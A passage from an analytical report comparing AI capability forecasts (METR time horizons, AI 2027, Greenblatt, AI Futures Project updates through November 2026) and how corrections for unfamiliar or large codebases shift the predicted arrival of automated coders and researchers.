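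The 167-hour month also has to cover the learning and the job. If learning time grows as Greenblatt's estimate implies, a newcomer can finish in that month only a job that takes an insider about 72 hours. If onboarding took a working year of 2,000 hours, the horizon would need 3.6 doublings beyond METR's target just to cover it, which would take 14 months at four months per doubling (own arithmetic).

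On the other hand, AI systems might have to learn an unfamiliar codebase less often than people do. A company could save what one agent learned about a codebase and give it to every later agent, whereas each new employee has to start again. This is plausible because agents already continue long projects from written summaries, but nobody seems to have tested it on knowledge that a company's staff never wrote down.

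METR's argument therefore discusses context explicitly, but context changes no number in its forecast. The forecast accounts for size only through the length of its target. The paper does allow for measurement error in general. Kwa and colleagues expect that in under a decade agents will do a large fraction of the software tasks that take people days or weeks, even if the measurements are off by a factor of ten, which is as large as Newman's context factor.

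### Raising the target in the AI 2027 forecast

AI 2027 is a scenario, published in April 2025, in which AI systems take over AI research within a few years. Its dates are based partly on *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), which includes contributions from three professional forecasters at FutureSearch. It forecasts when a "superhuman coder" will arrive, an AI system that can do any coding task that the best engineer at a leading AI company does. With 5% of its computing power, the company could run 30 times as many of these agents as it has research engineers, each finishing tasks 30 times as fast as the best engineer.

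The first method extends METR's trend from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon of 15 minutes, using a doubling time of 4.5 months (80% interval: 2.5 to 9 months). It then adds about four months for the required cost and speed, and subtracts about one month because companies have better models internally than they have released.

Lifland puts the required horizon at six months of work if the human times come from the best engineers doing real jobs with strong incentives. He raises this to ten years for METR's tasks and baseliners, partly because the benchmark leaves out difficulties such as poor feedback. He also raises it because METR's baseliners were slower than those engineers, since they weren't the best in the world, weren't always experts in the task, and were new to the code.

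Lifland explicitly includes context in the 20-fold increase, though he doesn't say how much of the increase it accounts for. He cites METR's 5- to 18-fold slowdown, but adds that familiarity would matter less on longer tasks because there would be time to acquire context. Greenblatt made the same objection to Newman. Lifland's 80% interval for the requirement runs from one month to 1,200 years, so even a factor of 18 is small compared with the uncertainty.

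Jurkovic requires a horizon of only 1.5 months. He notes that human baseliners have a horizon of around 90 minutes, so AI systems might outperform people on many coding tasks at that level. His requirement is 80 times shorter than Lifland's by this report's calculation, yet both got a median of 2027 from this method.

Accelerating growth helps explain how such different requirements can give similar dates. Lifland gave a 45% chance, and Jurkovic 40%, that each doubling would take 10% less time than the one before. On a steady trend, raising the requirement from six months to ten years delays the forecast date by 19 months. If each doubling takes 10% less time, the delay is less than five months, because the extra doublings come at the end, when they are fastest. A factor of two for unfamiliar code would add 4.5 months on the steady trend and less than one on the accelerating trend (own arithmetic,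 leaving out the rest of the model).

### Adding months for complex codebases

The second method starts from RE-Bench, METR's set of machine-learning research problems. Lifland and Jurkovic forecast when AI systems will score 1.5 on it, which they think is about what the best person could achieve in eight hours. A fitted curve reaches that score in 2026. They then estimate how many months of progress lie between such a system and a superhuman coder, with a separate estimate for each thing RE-Bench leaves out.

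One of these gaps is handling complex codebases. Before crossing it, a system can complete month-long projects that change up to 10,000 lines, in files totaling up to 20,000 lines. Afterwards, it can complete projects that change more than 20,000 lines, in files totaling more than 500,000 lines. In both cases it has clear instructions and tests, and succeeds 80% of the time.

The main change is in the amount of existing code around the work. Before the gap, the affected files contain twice as many lines as the project modifies, and after it they contain 25 times as many (own arithmetic). Lifland and Jurkovic attribute the low ratio on METR's tasks to the suite's emphasis on work that needs little context. Counting the surrounding code is a reasonable way to measure context, but it misses knowledge that isn't in the files, such as why an earlier attempt failed.

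Lifland and Jurkovic both estimate three months for this gap, with an 80% interval of 0.5 to 18 months. Their calculation has four steps:

1. Changing twice as many lines, in files 25 times as large, is about as hard as a fourfold increase in code overall, because the amount changed matters more than the amount surrounding it.
2. On METR's tasks, the amount of code grows in proportion to the time horizon, so a fourfold increase takes two doublings.
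3. At three months per doubling, that is six months.
4. They halve the result, because the amount of code AI systems can handle would grow faster if tasks weren't also getting harder in other ways.

FutureSearch's forecasters estimate 11 months, with an interval of 2.4 to 33.9 months. They object that few data points support the growth in code size and that a system might need to understand a million lines to make the necessary changes. They are also unsure how finding and fixing a bug in a large program compares with writing a new program of the same length. Their explanation refers to a tenfold increase, from 10,000 to 100,000 lines, while the published milestone has a 25-fold increase. Their estimate might have been even longer if they had used the published sizes.

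The code sizes are rough. RE-Bench solutions change about 250 lines in eight hours. Lifland and Jurkovic treat a month as 20 times longer, which would give 5,000 changed lines, half their published figure. Scaling lines in proportion to time assumes a scale exponent of 1. COCOMO II's nominal exponent of 1.10 would reduce the 5,000 lines to about 3,800 (own arithmetic), so the choice of exponent matters less here than the rounding up to the published figure.

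Converting these gaps at 4.5 months per doubling makes them comparable with a context multiplier. A three-month gap multiplies the required horizon by 1.6, and an 11-month gap multiplies it by 5.4 (own arithmetic). Greenblatt's usual range of 2 to 4 for a month-long job lies between these values. The agreement is only approximate support for either estimate, because the forecasters were estimating how hard large codebases are for AI systems, while Greenblatt was estimating how much such codebases slow people down.

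The gap has a modest effect on the final date. It makes up about 7% of Lifland's total and 15% of FutureSearch's. We calculated these shares by adding the medians of all the gaps in each forecast, and the median of the total would differ. Lifland allows 18 months for longer tasks and six months for working without ready-made tests. Most of the effect of size comes from the allowance for longer tasks.

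#### The revisions of May 2025

Lifland revised both methods within a few weeks, after suggestions from Peter Johnson. His median moved from August 2027 to February 2029 for the first method and from December 2028 to March 2030 for the second. The largest change, a better treatment of diminishing returns in software research, added 13 months to the first and eight to the second. The listed changes did not include the allowance for complex codebases or the ten-year requirement.

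Another change does affect corrections for context. The probability of accelerating growth now rises with the horizon, whereas the original model fixed it at the start. Lifland also warns that anyone who greatly lowers the starting horizon should lower the probability that growth accelerates from that point. Otherwise, dividing the 15-minute starting horizon by ten to account for unfamiliar code could add only about two and a half months to the forecast, because growth would begin accelerating from a shorter horizon. On a steady trend, the same correction would add 15 months (own arithmetic).

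Lifland gives the second method significantly more weight because he prefers to estimate the gaps explicitly rather than adjust the required horizon for them. Explicit estimates make the assumptions easier to criticise, as FutureSearch's reply shows. But the estimates for codebases are still not well measured, because none comes from a test in which only the surrounding code changed.

### Greenblatt's separate horizons

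Greenblatt distinguishes between an AI system's horizon on METR's tasks and the length of the real jobs it can do. In 2025 he assumed that a system would need a 16-hour horizon on METR's suite to complete reasonably self-contained eight-hour engineering tasks inside an AI company about half the time. He described this assumption as charitable to people who expected very fast progress.

At the 170-day doubling time he used, METR's measure would reach 16 hours in about 1.3 years. His factor of two made the forecast 170 days later. Claude Mythos Preview reached roughly 16 hours in the spring of 2026, several months ahead of his extrapolation, because growth was faster than he assumed. That error offset much of the correction.

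His March 2026 factor of two to three for ordinary company work is a similar correction, and he saw no sign that the gap was growing rapidly. It would reduce a 12-hour horizon for Opus 4.6 to four to six hours. If horizons double every four months, it delays a forecast by four to six months (own arithmetic).

A random sample of company work includes unfamiliar code, unclear instructions and jobs of different sizes, so one factor covers all three. But that factor doesn't show how much of the gap comes from context, and it would change if a company began giving its agents different work.

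OpenAI's October 2026 results on its own research tasks suggest a larger gap with METR's chart, at least fivefold if the slope β is 1 (own arithmetic). Those tasks aren't a random sample of engineering work, so the results don't refute Greenblatt's estimate, but his range now looks more like a lower bound for difficult company projects.

The table converts the corrections to factors by which the horizon would have to grow (own arithmetic for the two codebase gaps).

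| Forecast | Factor | How context enters | How size enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kwa and colleagues, one-month target | 1 | Explicit in the argument, absent from the calculation | Through the length of the target |
| Lifland, ten-year requirement | 20 | Explicit, combined with other differences | Through the length of the target |
| Lifland and Jurkovic, codebase gap | 1.6 | Explicit, as surrounding code | Explicit, in lines |
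| FutureSearch, codebase gap | 5.4 | Explicit, as surrounding code | Explicit, in lines |
| Greenblatt, company work | 2 to 3 | Implicit in the sample of tasks | Implicit in the sample of tasks |

Lifland's 20 and Greenblatt's 2 to 3 each cover many differences at once. Greenblatt is describing today's systems on today's company tasks, while Lifland is estimating what it would take to replace the best engineers on the hardest projects, and he wants a large margin for that.

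### How the growth curve can outweigh the correction

The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, later built a model that forecasts an "automated coder". This is an AI system so useful that the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The model's original version used METR's horizons to estimate how much effective compute (training computation adjusted for better software) such a system would need.

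Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its authors, originally required an 80% horizon of three years. In April 2026, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), he reduced this to one year because Opus 4.6 impressed him. He also shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to four, after METR's new suite showed a faster trend and new models stayed on that trend. His median for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030.

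The stated reasons don't include the size of codebases or the effort of learning them. These factors may have influenced Kokotajlo's choice of one year, but a reader can't separate them from his general impression of the model. On a steady trend of one doubling every four months, cutting the requirement to a third saves about six months (own arithmetic), so the other changes must account for much of the revision.

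The model also has a "doubling difficulty growth factor". Each doubling of the horizon is as hard as the one before if the factor is 1, easier if it is below 1, and harder if it is above 1. The table shows how the factor interacts with the required horizon. It starts from Opus 4.6's 80% horizon of about 70 minutes in February 2026, assumes the first doubling takes four months, and counts a year as 2,000 working hours. The last two columns start from the one-year requirement (own arithmetic).

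| Growth factor | One-year requirement | Three-year requirement | Delay from a context factor of 2 | Delay from a context factor of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | May 2028 | July 2028 | 1 month | 4 months |
| 1 | September 2029 | March 2030 | 4 months | 13 months |
| 1.1 | January 2032 | July 2033 | 11 months | 41 months |

The full model applies the growth factor to effective compute and lets AI systems speed up research, but the simple version still shows how much the curve matters. Changing the growth factor from 0.9 to 1.1 moves the one-year date by more than three and a half years. Using Newman's factor of ten instead of Greenblatt's factor of two moves it by less than three months when doublings get easier, and by two and a half years when they get harder.

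In his METR note, Kwa says this parameter can move the arrival of the first automated coder between 2028 and 2050, and that there is little data on its true value. He accepts that there is a good argument for horizons eventually growing faster than exponentially, but he objects to treating the date as well determined before anyone knows how strong the effect is.

One of the model's authors replied that the date can move even further, because the parameter also allows doublings to become harder. With that author's other settings and a factor of exactly 1, the forecast date for the automated coder was 2035. The author gave this date little weight, partly because people also disagree about the horizon an automated coder needs. In replying this way, the author conceded most of Kwa's point. A reasonable correction for unfamiliar code can still have an almost arbitrary effect on the date, depending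 on the curve it is combined with.

### Forecasting from speed-ups instead

By August 2026 Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, who built the model, had begun to rely less on horizons. Their *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* calls the method's weaknesses "huge", because it's unclear what horizon an automated coder needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. The update adds forecasts based on AI company revenue and on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers, and gives uplift the most weight.

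The simple version of the uplift method assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially:

time remaining = doubling time × log2((required uplift − 1) / (current uplift − 1))

Kokotajlo's central estimates are a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a required uplift of 20. The ratio is 19, or 4.2 doublings. These would take about 21 months, which gives a date in spring 2028 (own arithmetic).

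This forecast accounts for context and size implicitly, through its estimate of how much agents speed up engineers. The engineers work on their own company's code, so the speed-up is smaller if an agent lacks knowledge that they have. There is therefore no need to convert a newcomer's hours into an insider's. The estimate also accounts for the size of large projects, provided it includes the time spent dividing up the work and fixing the results.

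Current uplift is hard to measure. The AI Futures Project cites a range of 1.04 to 1.2 from METR's follow-up developer study, which METR considers too low, and an average of 4 from an April 2026 survey of Anthropic staff. With Kokotajlo's other figures unchanged, the automated coder is 33 months away if current uplift is 1.2 and 13 months away if it is 4 (own arithmetic). That 20-month difference is larger than the 13-month delay from Newman's tenfold context factor, assuming a steady four-month doubling time.

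A reader of the August post raised the more basic objection that making programmers faster, by however much, doesn't show that a company could do without them. If the last thing human engineers contribute is context, meaning knowledge of the project that the agents lack, the company could still need a few of them even when uplift is very high. The full model partly allows for this by letting some coding tasks remain difficult for AI long after most have become easy.

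Forecasts based on horizons, uplift and revenue all gave similar dates, which the authors found encouraging. They acknowledge that they may have unconsciously chosen parameters that confirmed their existing views, and Lifland had seen the simple uplift model's results before setting his own values for it. The agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among three independent measurements would be.

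### The November 2026 update

The newest forecast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026), depends even less on the length of human tasks. It responds to a METR investigation that estimated Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it had historically. METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration.

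All the authors now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They define this as the point when a company would rather rely entirely on automated researchers than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, gave this a 50% chance of happening before 2029. It's a different milestone from the automated coder, so the two sets of dates aren't directly comparable. The authors say they published quickly and may have made modelling errors, but they doubt these would change the main conclusion.

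The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of the change but puts the chance of such a researcher in 2027 somewhat under 50%. He warns that small differences in how fast progress accelerates can change the date dramatically, the same sensitivity Kwa criticised in the horizon model.

METR's estimate is also well above what Greenblatt expected. In 2025 he thought systems able to do eight-hour company jobs would double engineers' speed but make overall AI progress only about 15% faster, because engineering is only one input. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Greenblatt expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026.

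If METR is right, AI has contributed a great deal at Anthropic despite the difficulty of working in company codebases. The agents may not have overcome that difficulty themselves, since staff who know the code could be choosing suitable tasks and supplying the context the agents lack. METR analysed possible bottlenecks in its full report, but Anthropic redacted that analysis, so outsiders can't tell whether context was one of them.
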